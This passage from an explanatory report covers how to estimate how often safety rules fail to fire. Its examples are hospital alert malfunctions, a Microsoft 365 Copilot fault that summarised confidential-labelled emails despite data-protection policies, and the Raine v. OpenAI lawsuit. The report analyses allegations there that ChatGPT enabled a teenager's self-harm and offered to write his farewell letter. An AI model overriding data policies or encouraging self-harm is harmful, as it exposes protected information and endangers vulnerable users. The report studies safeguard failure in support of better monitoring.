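Labelling mistakes can badly distort an estimate when misses are this rare. Dobi and colleagues point out that if 0.1% of items are violations and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless items, about half of the violations it reports are false. In the sample of 3,000, a labeller with that error rate would wrongly report about three misses on average, so all three of the reported misses could be mistakes.

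An operator who knows the labeller's error rates can correct for them:

true share = (reported share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

For example, if the labeller reports misses in 0.2% of events, wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones and detects 90% of real misses, the true share is about 0.11%. But the operator has to measure the false-positive rate very precisely, because if it were 0.15% instead of 0.1%, the true share would be about half as large.

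Having an expert check every miss the labeller reports is often simpler, because there are so few. This removes false reports but doesn't recover misses the labeller overlooked. If the labeller is a language model that classifies £9,000 as a small payment, as the payment check does, neither will find the miss. A reviewer who sees only the payment record also can't tell whether someone gave the required approval.

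Random sampling also covers only logged events. If the log doesn't include card payments, even reviewing every logged event would miss them.

### Estimating a total from two detectors

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method, *capture-recapture*, can estimate how many demands two detectors both missed.

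Suppose the payment rule correctly identifies 180 demands in a year, and a separate audit identifies 120. They have 90 in common, so together they found 210. Of the audit's 120 demands, the rule had found 90, or 75%. If the rule also found 75% of all demands, the total is

180 × 120 / 90 = 240

This suggests that 30 demands were missed by both detectors and that the rule's miss rate is 25%. Counting only the 210 known demands would have given 14%. For small counts, statisticians often use Chapman's version of the formula, which adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result. It also gives about 240 demands here.

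The calculation assumes that the two detectors miss demands independently. If both tend to miss the same demands, their detections overlap more than they would by chance, and the estimated total is too low. Suppose there were another 60 demands on the card portal, which neither the rule nor the audit covers. The true total would be 300 and the rule's miss rate 40%, but the three counts would not change, so the formula would still give 240.

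Detectors from the same source are especially likely to miss the same cases. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) compares programs that detect AI-written text, including two from one developer, Pangram. On one benchmark, Pangram 4 missed 4% of the AI-written texts that the developer's open model found, but 36% of those the open model missed. A capture-recapture estimate would put Pangram 4's miss rate at 4%, since it uses only the texts that the open model found. If the open model missed a fifth of all the AI-written texts, Pangram 4's actual miss rate would be about 10%. The same problem could arise if the rule and the audit use two language models from one company.

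False alarms raise the estimate instead, because the two lists are less likely to share them than correct finds. If 30 of the rule's 180 finds were false alarms that the audit didn't repeat, the corrected estimate would be 150 × 120 / 90 = 200, not 240. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) calculates the size of this error when one list is complete and correct. If only half the entries in the other list are correct, the estimate is twice the true total. Someone therefore has to check both lists for false alarms before comparing them.

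*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested capture-recapture where the true total was known. In each test run, two programs replayed the recorded actions of AI agents while a separate program counted every action. Partway through, Theodoro shut down the relays for two activity logs, so both logs lost records. Theodoro then estimated the total by comparing the combined logs with a third record, the changes the actions had left in the data at the end.

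The 95% interval contained the true total in 269 of 277 usable runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs because of technical faults, and counting them all as failures would lower the success rate from 97% to 90%. With only the two activity logs, the interval contained the true total in 10 of the 277 runs, and the estimate was too low by 54 actions on average, out of roughly 316 to 353. The logs had lost many of the same actions in the same outage, so the overlap between them made the losses look smaller than they were.

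Nothing in the estimates showed that they were wrong. In an earlier simulation, Theodoro made the logs a fifth more likely to lose actions that left no trace in the final data. The interval then contained the true total only 19% of the time, yet it was barely wider than before. An operator therefore has to judge from the system's design whether two detectors are independent enough. The company could avoid estimating the payments agent's unlogged payments by comparing its log with complete statements from its bank and card provider.

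### How often to test a rule that can break

Sampling and capture-recapture estimate how many activations were missed over a past period. Planted tests can also limit how long a broken rule goes unnoticed, depending on how often the operator repeats them. Safety engineers call the chance that a protection will fail when it is needed its *probability of failure on demand*. For a protection that breaks silently, they estimate this probability from how often it breaks and the time between tests.

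Suppose a rule breaks at an average rate of λ times a year, and someone tests it every T years and repairs it at once if it is broken. If λT is small, the chance of a break between two tests is about λT. A break is equally likely at any point in that period, so on average the rule stays broken for half of it. The average share of time for which the rule is not working is therefore about

λT / 2

A payment hold that breaks once every five years on average has a λ of 0.2 per year. The payments agent makes 40 large payments a month, or 480 a year.

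| Time between tests | Share of time broken | Unheld large payments per year (average) |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 10% | 48 |
| One month | 0.8% | 4 |
| One week | 0.2% | 1 |

Testing weekly instead of yearly reduces the expected number of misses by a factor of 52. With yearly tests, the average of 48 misses a year would be spread unevenly. Most years would have no misses from this cause, but a single break would let through about 240 large payments on average before anyone found it. An operator who monitors how often the rule fires might notice a break sooner, provided that demands are frequent enough.

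The formula assumes that the test can detect every kind of break. Suppose a quarter of the breaks affect only the card portal, which the weekly test doesn't use, and the company finds them only in a full inspection every two years. The rule would then fail to cover the card portal about 5% of the time, even if the company ran the existing test every day.

It also assumes that breaks are equally likely at any time, although software often breaks when someone changes it. Classen and colleagues recommend testing hospital systems at least once a year or after upgrades. Co and colleagues want hospitals to test AI tools for drug orders similarly, perhaps more than once a year, because the tools' performance can drift as local data change. A sensible schedule for an AI agent would include regular tests and an extra test after every change to the model, prompt, tools or the rule's settings.

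λT/2 estimates only the share of demands missed while the rule is broken, so it leaves out those that a working rule fails to recognise. If the payment hold misses 20% of large payments even when working, weekly tests can't bring its miss rate below 20%.

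## Hospital alerts that stopped firing

A planted test shows whether a rule works on the day of the test. Researchers need years of records from a system in daily use to find out how real rules break and how long they stay broken. Hospitals have some of the best such records. Their *clinical decision support* systems compare each patient's record with written rules and alert staff when the record meets a rule's conditions. These systems are a form of AI in the same tradition as the cancer adviser ONCOCIN, and hospitals have used them for decades.

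A hospital's system logs each time an alert fires, and an analyst can read the short piece of logic behind the alert. The hospital also keeps prescriptions and laboratory results, so a researcher can work out which patients should have triggered it. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) had all of this evidence when they investigated four faults at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston for *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*. The hospital had written its own record software, so they could also read the source code and interview the developers.

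Even these records are incomplete. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* (2024) describes a trial of alerts about blood thinners. When an alert led a doctor to change a prescription, the record system did not store the original order, so the researchers couldn't document the mistake or confirm that the alert had fired correctly.

### A drug code that changed

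Amiodarone treats irregular heartbeats but often disturbs the thyroid. The Boston hospital had an alert that suggested a thyroid test for any patient who had taken the drug for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year. In February 2013, one of the researchers tried to show this alert while demonstrating the software, but it didn't appear for several test patients who had taken amiodarone for more than a year and had never had the test.

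The team traced the fault to November 2009, when the software's internal code for amiodarone changed from 40 to 7099. Nobody updated the rule, which still checked for 40. The hospital corrected the rule the day after the demonstration, which had unintentionally served as a planted test.

This was a recognition failure, because the rule examined the new patients' records but did not match their drug code.

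The alert stopped firing gradually. Patients already taking amiodarone kept code 40 in their records, so it continued to fire for them. Patients who started the drug after the change had code 7099, but none of them was due for an alert until a year later, so the fault had no visible effect for the first year. After that, firings fell slowly as the earlier patients stopped taking the drug and new ones took their place. On a chart, this looked much like a gradual decline in use of the drug.

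To estimate the loss, Wright and colleagues fitted a linear model to the alert's daily firings from before and after the faulty period. The model allowed for a gradual rise over the years and for quieter weekends. They then used it to predict how often a working alert would have fired during the fault:

33,293 expected firings − 23,519 actual firings = 9,774 missed firings

The alert missed about 29% of its expected firings over roughly 39 months, but none in the first year. If the expected firings were spread evenly, about 23,000 of them fell in the last 27 months, and the alert missed around 42% of those, with the share necessarily higher by the end.

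The estimate depends on the model's baseline firing rate. Some patients had been overdue for a test for years, and they all began to trigger the alert when the hospital repaired it. If that backlog raised the counts after the repair, the model's expected count for the period of the fault would be too high. The estimate could also be too low, because a patient who is tested after a working alert stops triggering it for a year, while an untested patient remains due each time someone opens the chart. The broken alert may therefore have missed more firings than a working alert would have produced.

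### Two stray clauses

After this discovery, the team plotted the firing history of all 201 active alerts and looked for odd patterns. One alert that stood out immediately suggested a blood lead test for children between 23 and 29 months old who had no result from the past six months. Massachusetts law requires regular lead testing of children. The alert's firings dropped abruptly in 2009, stopped, and resumed abruptly in 2011, while similar alerts for children aged one, three and four kept firing as usual.

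Finding the cause took much longer. The hospital's analysts were supposed to record every rule change by hand in a separate database, but it showed no change to this rule since 2006. The way the software stored ages and lead results hadn't changed either. The team searched the source code and found a little-known audit log that recorded rule edits automatically. It suggested that someone had edited the rule several times around the dates when the alert stopped and restarted. But because of a bug in the log, the team couldn't reconstruct the order or exact dates of the edits.

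The team finally had backup tapes restored from one month before and one month after the malfunction, and read the rule as it stood then. It had gained two clauses, one about gender and one about smoking. Each clause needs a value to match, such as "female" or "current smoker", but whoever added them had left the values blank. The software treated a blank clause as false, so no child could meet all the conditions.

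The rule still ran, so this too is best classed as a recognition failure, although the effect was the same as switching the rule off. A single test patient could have exposed the fault. So could a search for unreachable rules, like those the expert-system program CHECK ran in the 1980s, which would have needed no patient data. Wright and colleagues suspect that an analyst meant to edit a different rule and opened this one by mistake. The analyst would then have tested the rule they thought they had changed, and the hospital had no process for retesting the others. Someone later removed the two clauses, again without recording it.

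By the model's estimate, the alert failed to fire 176,708 times in 850 days, or about 208 times a day. The number of children affected was probably far smaller, because the software generated the alert again whenever a new user opened a child's chart or someone changed it. For example, if four staff members open one child's chart at each of two visits, that adds eight missed firings but affects only one child. Some of the affected children will have had the test anyway because their doctors remembered it. A count of missed firings can therefore measure how badly a rule failed, but not how many patients were affected or harmed.

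The other two Boston faults produced too many alerts instead of too few.

| Fault | Effect on firings | Duration | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed code for amiodarone | 9,774 missed | About 39 months | Chance demonstration |
| Stray clauses in the lead-test rule | 176,708 missed | 850 days | Review of firing charts |
| Software upgrade | 859,182 extra, across all alerts | A few days | Reports from users |
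| Failure of a drug classification service | 69,592 extra | 19 days | Reports from users |

After the software upgrade, a healthy two-month-old boy's record showed reminders for a mammogram and a Pap smear, and many users complained at once. In the last case, an outside service stopped classifying any drug as an antiplatelet, a class that includes aspirin. Doctors then received alerts to prescribe antiplatelet drugs to heart patients who were already taking them.

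That last fault caused extra alerts because the rule used the drug list to exclude patients, and the outage left the list empty. If the rule had used the list to find patients who needed monitoring, the same outage would have stopped the alerts, and users would have had much less reason to complain.

### A small survey

To find out whether other hospitals had similar problems, Wright and colleagues emailed a survey to a professional mailing list for chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee a hospital's computer systems. Of the 29 people who replied, 27 said their organisation had experienced at least one malfunction, and 19 reported malfunctions at least once a year. The most common contributing factors were upgrades to the record software and changes to codes or data fields, each named by 18 people. Twelve people named a rule that someone had accidentally switched on or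 off.

Only two respondents were very confident that their procedures would prevent or detect every malfunction before it reached users, and none was totally confident. Eighteen were "not very" or "not at all" confident.

The 93% figure is weak evidence of how common malfunctions are. People who have had trouble with alerts are more likely to answer a survey about them, and 29 volunteers from one mailing list don't represent American hospitals. Two of the printed answer options, "1–6 times a year" and "4 or more", also overlap. More importantly for the study of misses, the survey covered malfunctions of every kind, so it doesn't show how many of these hospitals had alerts that failed to fire. The researchers describe the sample as nonrepresentative and use the survey only to show that malfunctions were not limited to Boston.

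### Sorting 68 malfunctions

Wright, Ai and colleagues published a larger collection of cases in 2018, in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*. They interviewed staff at five health care organisations, invited reports through an online form, searched firing logs from five record systems and read the comments that doctors type when they dismiss an alert. They found 82 cases and excluded 14 that lacked detail or were unrelated to decision support, leaving 68 from 14 sites.

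The researchers then sorted the cases repeatedly until stable groups emerged. Their taxonomy classifies each malfunction by its cause, how people discovered it, whether it was there from the start, and how it affected the alert's firing. The taxonomy lists ten causes, and the table adds the class of miss that each would most naturally produce when it keeps an alert from firing.

| Cause | Cases | Class of miss |
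|---|---|---|
| Sound design, built incorrectly | 14 | Usually recognition |
| Faulty design | 11 | Recognition, unless the adopted rule was itself too narrow |
| New code or term, rule not updated | 10 | Recognition |
| Defect in the record software | 10 | Any of the five |
| Move between computer environments | 7 | Presence if the rule is lost, recognition if its drug list is lost |
| New value or unit | 6 | Recognition |
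| Failure of an outside service | 4 | Presence, or action if the result is lost on its way back |
| Alert text doesn't match the logic | 3 | Usually none |
| Rule switched on or off by mistake | 2 | Presence |
| Change to a component that several rules share | 1 | Recognition |

The match is loose because the taxonomy classifies failures by what went wrong in building or maintaining a rule, while the five classes are based on the stage at which the rule failed. Design faults are the hardest to assign to a class. In one example, a rule was supposed to cover all forms of the blood thinner heparin, but the expert who specified it listed only one. Failing to alert for patients on the other forms counts as a miss only if the hospital had adopted a policy covering all heparins.

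The counts also can't be used to calculate shares of misses, because they include every kind of malfunction. In 33 of the 68 cases, the rule fired when it shouldn't have, and in 18 it failed to fire when it should have. In another 14, it fired for the right patients but showed the wrong text or suggested the wrong action, and in 3 it slowed the system down.

Those 18 cases are 26% of the collection, but the true share of silent faults is probably higher. End users discovered 37 of the 68 malfunctions, while a review of firing data found 17, and users notice an absurd alert far more readily than a missing one. A doctor who has never seen the lead-test reminder has no reason to expect it on a particular chart. Users who notice a problem may also not tell anyone who can fix it. In Boston, staff often knew about the malfunctions, but software developers and the leaders responsible for patient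 safety mostly did not.

The 17 cases from firing data are no better a guide to ordinary practice, because Wright and colleagues went looking for them, and a hospital that doesn't check its logs would have found fewer. They obtained at least a year of daily counts for each of the five record systems and investigated the spikes, dips and sudden steps.

Users may not report alerts that stop firing. In one of the silent cases, a hospital sent its orders for scans to an outside service, which returned advice on whether each scan was appropriate. A connection fault kept the results from reaching the record system for four days, so no alerts appeared, and nobody complained. Staff learned of the fault because automatic monitoring warned them that a rule that usually fired more than 1,000 times a day had stopped firing.

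### How firing-rate monitoring works

Monitoring of this kind compares a rule's recent firings with its past. A common tool is the *c-chart*, a graph of counts per week or month with limits on either side of the average. If events arrive independently at a steady rate, the standard deviation of the count is about the square root of its average, so the usual limits are

average ± 3 × √average

The payment check from the first section fires 48 times a month. The square root of 48 is about 6.9, and the limits are three times that distance above and below 48, at roughly 27 and 69. A month with no holds would therefore be well below the lower limit.

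A partial failure is harder to detect. If the check fired a third less often, averaging 32 times a month, its count would fall below 27 in only about one month in five. Analysts therefore also look for patterns such as eight monthly counts in a row on the same side of the average. This test would almost certainly catch the drop to 32, but only after eight months.

A rule that rarely fires can also fail unnoticed. When a rule averages fewer than nine firings a month, the lower limit is below zero, so even a month with no firings doesn't fall below it. An operator can get larger counts by using longer periods, but then has to wait longer for each count.

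Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, looked for malfunctions at Oregon Health and Science University using both c-charts and inspection by eye. They examined 226 alert rules over five years, or 8,300 months of rule activity. Unlike the Boston hospital, this one used commercial software, as most American hospitals do.

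An expert reviewed every rule's history and picked out 21 rules with suspicious changes. After investigation, 4 were confirmed as malfunctions, 8 were explained as expected changes, and 9 could not be classified. Neither users nor analysts had noticed any of the 4 malfunctions before the study. In 3 of them, the rule failed to fire when it should have.

The first of those concerned enoxaparin, an injected blood thinner. The hospital wanted doctors to order it through a special form that recorded who was managing the treatment. The alert fired when a doctor selected a dummy entry that the hospital's analysts had created for the drug. In mid-2015, routine maintenance of the pharmacy's drug list made the real entry available instead. Doctors began using the real entry, which the alert did not cover, and firings fell from about 60 to 100 a month to fewer than 10. This was a reach failure. Some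 doctors had saved the dummy entry among their favourites, so the alert still fired occasionally and would have passed a simple check that it had fired recently.

Another alert, which reminded staff to give an ordered flu vaccine before a patient went home, had a presence failure in two flu seasons. Analysts switched it off after each season and had to remember to switch it on again. In those two seasons they failed to do so because the person responsible was on leave.

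The third alert checked that a cancer clinic had recorded each patient's height, which doctors need to calculate many chemotherapy doses. It stopped firing after March 2014 because it applied to a department that no longer existed in the software. Departments in that system are mainly units for billing and scheduling, so a clinic can keep operating after its department is removed. If the clinic's patients moved to a new department in the software, this was another reach failure.

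The fourth fault made an alert about heart medication fire more than twice as often as before. An edit had expanded the list of drugs that should suppress the alert, which should have made it fire less often. The researchers never found out why it fired more.

Four faults in 8,300 months is about 1.2 a year for a hospital with 200 rules. If all nine unclassified cases were also faults, the rate would be almost four a year. Those cases remained unclassified largely because editing a rule in the record system overwrote its earlier version, and some of the changes were several years old. If someone had noticed the changes within days, the people involved might have remembered what they had done.

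### How many warnings are real

The c-charts could be used for only 154 of the 226 rules, because the others had no stable period to serve as a baseline. Among those 154, the charts flagged 18 of the 19 rules that the expert had judged suspicious by eye, plus 44 that had looked normal to the expert. Kassakian and colleagues report the 18 of 19 as a sensitivity of 95%, but that figure measures agreement with the expert, not the share of broken rules the charts detected.

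Of the 62 flagged rules, only 3 are known to have malfunctioned. Eight more were among the unclassified cases, and the researchers didn't investigate the 44. An analyst who followed up every warning would therefore have spent most of their time on rules not known to have malfunctioned. The researchers could not apply the charts to the flu alert, because how often it fires varies with the season.

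More elaborate methods try to remove such regular patterns first. Liu, Wright and Hauskrecht, in *Change-Point Detection Method for Clinical Decision Support System Rule Monitoring*, separate the weekly cycle from a rule's daily alert counts. Their program then scores each possible date in the most recent 14 days by how much better the counts fit two different averages, one before the date and one after, than a single average. The highest score shows how likely it is that the rule has changed.

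The researchers tested the method on 22 known changes in 14 hospital rules and on artificial changes they added to the records of four others. Averaged over all false-alarm settings, their better version took 0.57 days to detect when firings fell by half, compared with 2.36 days for a program that assigned scores at random. These delays look short partly because the average includes settings that raise false alarms almost constantly. When firings fell by one-sixth, the times were 1.89 and 2.19 days, so the method was barely better than chance.

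The amiodarone fault developed much more slowly than that. Even if the alert's firings had fallen steadily to zero over the 27 months of visible decline, the drop every two weeks would have been less than 2% of the original volume. A program that checks only 14 days of data at a time has almost no chance of detecting such a change.

A different method may do better on gradual faults. *Using statistical anomaly detection models to find clinical decision support malfunctions* (Ray, McEvoy and colleagues, 2018) tested six statistical models on the histories of four alerts with known faults. Five of the models detected the faults in the lead-test alert and in a vaccine alert. The sixth, E-Divisive with Median, detected the fault in the amiodarone alert. An operator who wants to find both sudden and gradual failures may therefore need more than one model, and each additional model is likely to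 add false warnings.

Monitoring can also cover rules that work with machine learning. *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm* (2020) describes a shingles-vaccine alert that a learned model can suppress. The hospital's reports include both the number of alerts shown and the share suppressed. The share is useful because a model that suppresses too many alerts causes precedence failures, and the hospital could not distinguish these from a fall in patient visits using only the number shown.

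### Rules that were broken from the start

All these methods look for a change, so they can't find a rule that has always failed in the same way. Of the 68 malfunctions in the 2018 taxonomy, 37 were present from the day the rule went live, though these include false alarms and wrong texts as well as silent rules. A vaccine reminder in the collection was meant for adults over 18 but fired only for children because of a configuration error. Its daily counts might have been steady, and any baseline built from them would have made the fault look normal.

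To find such a fault, an analyst needs to estimate how often the rule should have fired, using a source other than the rule's own log. Pharmacy and laboratory records could show, for example, that 300 patients who have taken amiodarone for over a year are overdue for a thyroid test. If the alert has appeared for only 210 of them, it has missed 90, even though its history may look steady. The analyst has to search by the drug's name, because a search for code 40 would miss the same patients the rule missed.

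A hospital can also monitor the facts that a rule uses. One case in the taxonomy involved carbamazepine, an epilepsy drug that requires regular blood tests. An analyst noticed a sudden dip in prescriptions for one brand named in the monitoring rule. Doctors had switched to a new brand, Equetro, which nobody had added to the rule, so no alerts fired for patients taking it. This kind of review uncovered only 2 of the 68 malfunctions.

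The other remedy is to test the rules directly, but researchers disagree about how much testing is practical. After the Boston faults, Wright and colleagues recommended testing new and existing rules in the live system after any change to decision support and after major software upgrades. Kassakian and colleagues consider it unrealistic to test the rules after every change anywhere in the record system, because such changes are too frequent. Their enoxaparin fault supports this view, since it came from routine work on a pharmacy list that nobody regarded as a change to a safety rule. Automated tests would make frequent checks easier, but some hospitals in the taxonomy had policies against testing in the live system.

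### Lists that grow too long

The amiodarone and carbamazepine rules failed because their lists of drugs were too short. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes alerts that failed because a list was too long, so a list that updates itself would not solve the whole problem. The paper presents nine cases in which a rule ignored how a patient takes a drug, such as by mouth, by injection or as eye drops. In three of them, an alert did not fire when it should have.

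One hospital had an alert that suggested treatment for smokers who were not taking any medicine to help them quit. Its list of these medicines included varenicline, then sold as a tablet. In 2021, US regulators approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. When the spray entered the hospital's drug database, the software automatically added it to the list. The alert then stopped firing for smokers who used the spray for dry eyes, because they were counted as already taking medicine to quit. A researcher discovered the problem after seeing a Facebook advertisement for the spray.

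Several hospitals made a similar mistake with beta-blockers, which many heart patients need. Their alerts did not fire for patients who used timolol eye drops for glaucoma, because timolol is technically a beta-blocker. In both examples, the rule used a list of treatments that make the alert unnecessary. A rule misses patients when this kind of list is too long, or when a list of drugs that trigger an alert is too short. Anyone who maintains a list therefore needs to know how each rule uses it, and a shared list may serve both purposes.

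The third silent alert was meant to warn doctors against prescribing two blood thinners together. A system-wide setting suppressed warnings about duplicate drugs if the patient took them by different routes. That makes sense for an antifungal shampoo and an antifungal tablet, but taking one blood thinner by mouth and another by injection may be dangerous. This is a precedence failure, because the general exemption overrode the specific warning.

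A firing chart probably wouldn't reveal any of these faults. Few smokers use the nasal spray, so very few alerts would be missing, and the blood-thinner setting may have been there from the start. Wright and colleagues recommend searching the lists for any drug that appears in both a form that acts on the whole body and one that acts locally. They also suggest an automatic notice whenever an existing drug becomes available by a new route.

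The false alarms in the same series were easier to find. In three cases, doctors who dismissed an unnecessary alert typed a comment explaining what was wrong with it, which they could not do when an alert failed to appear.

### Starting from the alerts that fired

The same limitation affects methods that begin with the alerts staff dismiss most often. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) screened the approximately 1,500 different alerts that interrupted hospital staff at the Mayo Clinic between January and June 2023. They ranked the alerts by how often staff had overridden them, looked for rates that had at least doubled or halved, and showed the results to a panel of more than 30 experts.

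This was an efficient way to find alerts that waste people's time. Eleven of the 1,500 accounted for nearly half of all overrides, and the panel could review the worst of them in one session. One alert, about patients who lacked the right infection precautions, had risen sharply in April 2023, after the clinic stopped requiring everyone to wear masks. Its logic was correct, but it was interrupting nurses who considered infection surveillance outside their job.

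Al Wahsh and colleagues use "malfunctioning" mainly for alerts that staff override too often, so their method is not designed to find misses. A rule that never fired during the six months had no overrides and so never reached the panel. A halved rate could reveal a partial failure, but only in an alert that still fired often enough to rank near the top. To find the rules that never fired, the clinic would need to compare the log with a separate list of every rule that was supposed to be active.

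## Reported failures in AI assistants and chatbots

The hospital researchers had the rules, logs of when each rule fired, and the patients' records. When a commercial AI assistant fails, people outside the company usually have only a short service notice, a press statement or a lawsuit. They have to infer from these which rule was in force, what should have triggered it and what happened, and the company and those alleging the failure often disagree.

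### Confidential emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions and writes summaries using a company's emails and documents. Administrators can use a data loss prevention (DLP) policy to exclude sensitive material, such as every email and document labelled "Confidential". Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) gives an example of this policy working. A labelled email was sent about an invented "Project Bunny". When then asked about the project, Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content.

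In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised labelled emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite policies meant to prevent this. Customers first reported the problem on 21 January. In a service advisory on 3 February, Microsoft blamed a "code issue", and by 10 February it was rolling out a fix. The Stack reported that Microsoft was contacting "a subset" of affected users on 18 February and was still monitoring the rollout a day later. The fault therefore lasted at least 29 days for the last customers to get the fix.

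The fault may have begun long before 21 January, the start date given by CyberGuy, a consumer technology outlet, because that is only when customers first reported it. Microsoft's statements that month didn't disclose when the fault began, what the coding error was or how many organisations it affected. Office 365 for IT Pros asked for a report explaining whether the error had always existed or was introduced by a change. The answer matters for detection because a drop in blocked requests could reveal the error only if a change had introduced it.

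*Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Microsoft also said the fault gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see. This is plausible, since the users had written the emails themselves. But the policy restricted what Copilot could process, not what users could read, so every summary of a labelled email was a miss, even if only the email's author saw it.

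The evidence best fits a reach failure. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* reports that the rules were not applied in the two folders, which suggests that emails there bypassed the check. If Copilot did check those emails but misread their labels, the fault was a recognition failure. Microsoft's phrase "code issue" could describe either.

Nobody outside Microsoft can calculate a miss rate, because the number of requests that should have triggered the policy is not public. Copilot had about 15 million paid seats at the time, but a request counts only if the organisation had the policy and Copilot drew on a labelled email to answer it.

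A planted test could have found the fault with little effort. The Project Bunny email was such a test, and because the author had sent it, a copy would normally have been in Sent Items. Running the same test in January would probably have exposed the fault. The author's organisation was affected, but the author learned of the fault only from a reader's comment, after the fix had arrived.

Since July 2026, Copilot has shown a standard message whenever a DLP policy stops it from using content. Microsoft (2026) told administrators that the earlier messages had varied, which could make it hard for users to tell why content was unavailable. Its notice to them doesn't mention the earlier fault, and the protections did not change. The new message appears only when the rule works, so when the rule fails to trigger, users still see an ordinary summary. However, users who have learned to expect the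 message may be quicker to report a labelled email that Copilot summarises without it.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. According to their *First Amended Complaint*, OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, with confidence above 50% for 181 of them and above 90% for 23. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. The family alleges that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation despite these flags.

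The complaint attributes these flags to real-time monitoring by OpenAI, but it isn't certain that they existed at the time. Tech Policy Press quotes the same figures from the original complaint, which the family filed before they could have used the lawsuit to obtain OpenAI's internal records. OpenAI also offers its moderation classifier to outside developers, so the family's lawyers could have produced the scores later by running the saved chats through it. Scores produced that way would show what the classifier could recognise, but not that OpenAI's systems had flagged the chats while Adam was alive.

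If the flags did exist, the lack of intervention was a miss only if a rule required intervention. The complaint alleges that OpenAI could stop dangerous conversations and refer messages to human reviewers, but "chose not to deploy" these abilities for suicide and self-harm. If so, the family's complaint is about a missing rule, not one that failed to trigger. The family also wants the court to require ChatGPT to end conversations automatically when users discuss methods of suicide or self-harm (Los Angeles Times, 2025), which suggests the same.

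OpenAI had no rule to call the police about self-harm conversations. Axios' *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI flagged messages in which users threatened others but did not refer self-harm conversations to law enforcement.

The rules for the model's own replies are better candidates. OpenAI publishes these in its Model Spec, which replaced an earlier set of guidelines. The complaint quotes three versions.

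| Version | What it required on self-harm | In force during Adam's regular use |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 guidelines | Refuse requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm | No |
| Model Spec, 8 May 2024 | Encourage the user to seek support, give crisis resources when applicable, do not encourage or enable self-harm, do not change or quit the conversation | Yes |
| Model Spec, 12 February 2025 | Similar duties, plus trying to prevent imminent real-world harm | Yes, for the last two months |

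The family argues that the 2022 guidelines banned all discussion of suicide and that OpenAI removed this protection to keep users engaged. The quoted text covers only requests for certain kinds of content, and OpenAI replaced those guidelines in May 2024, before Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September. The later versions required the model not to quit the conversation, so staying in it was compliance rather than a miss, whether or not the rule was a good one.

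ChatGPT may have failed to carry out the two remaining duties. One was to give crisis resources when applicable. OpenAI said in a November 2025 court filing that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times (Claims Journal, 2025). The complaint alleges that ChatGPT often gave no warning, even in a first exchange.

Both sides could be right, because the 377 flags and 100 referrals count different things. The difference between them, 277, is therefore not a count of missed referrals. Several flagged messages may belong to one exchange that needed only one referral, and some referrals may have followed messages that had no flag. To count misses, someone would have to read the full chats, mark each point at which the Model Spec called for crisis resources, and check whether the reply included them.

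The other duty was not to encourage or enable self-harm, and even 100 referrals would not show that ChatGPT met it. The complaint quotes replies that the family says gave Adam practical help, and one in which ChatGPT offered to help write a farewell letter. If the quotations are accurate and in context, they are the strongest evidence of misses in the case.

If the family's explanation is correct, this was a precedence failure. They argue that the Model Spec's instruction to ChatGPT to "assume best intentions" overrode the safety rules. They also quote a reply in which ChatGPT wrote that it knew what Adam was asking. That counts against a recognition failure, though a model's statement that it understands is weak evidence of how it produced the reply. The moderation system may have failed separately. The complaint alleges that the system gave a 0% self-harm score to the last image Adam uploaded,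 which would be a recognition failure if any required rule depended on that score.

OpenAI has offered a different explanation for failures of this kind. On the day the family sued, it acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line at first, the company wrote, but after many messages give an answer that goes against its safeguards. This resembles the fading seen in experiments on rules that stay in a model's context. OpenAI was describing ChatGPT in general, however, rather than Adam's conversations. The family regards the explanation as a distraction from OpenAI's decision to change the rules.

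The complaint also cites test results from OpenAI's report on GPT-5, a later model. GPT-4o, the model Adam used, handled 100% of requests for self-harm instructions correctly in single-prompt tests, but only 73.5% in tests with longer dialogues. Conversation length may not explain the whole difference, because the two tests used different prompts and the second set may have been harder. Even so, an operator who relied on the single-prompt test would have concluded that the rule never failed.

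OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Whether it did is a separate question from whether a safety rule failed, since a chatbot can break a rule without causing a death, or contribute to a death while following every rule its developer adopted.

The case is still unresolved. A California court order on a *Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists it among the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, which Judge Ethan Schulman is handling together in San Francisco. In August 2026, he approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By 1 December the group had grown to 33 lawsuits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's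 Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, so the stricter law on defective products would not apply.

### Gavalas v. Google

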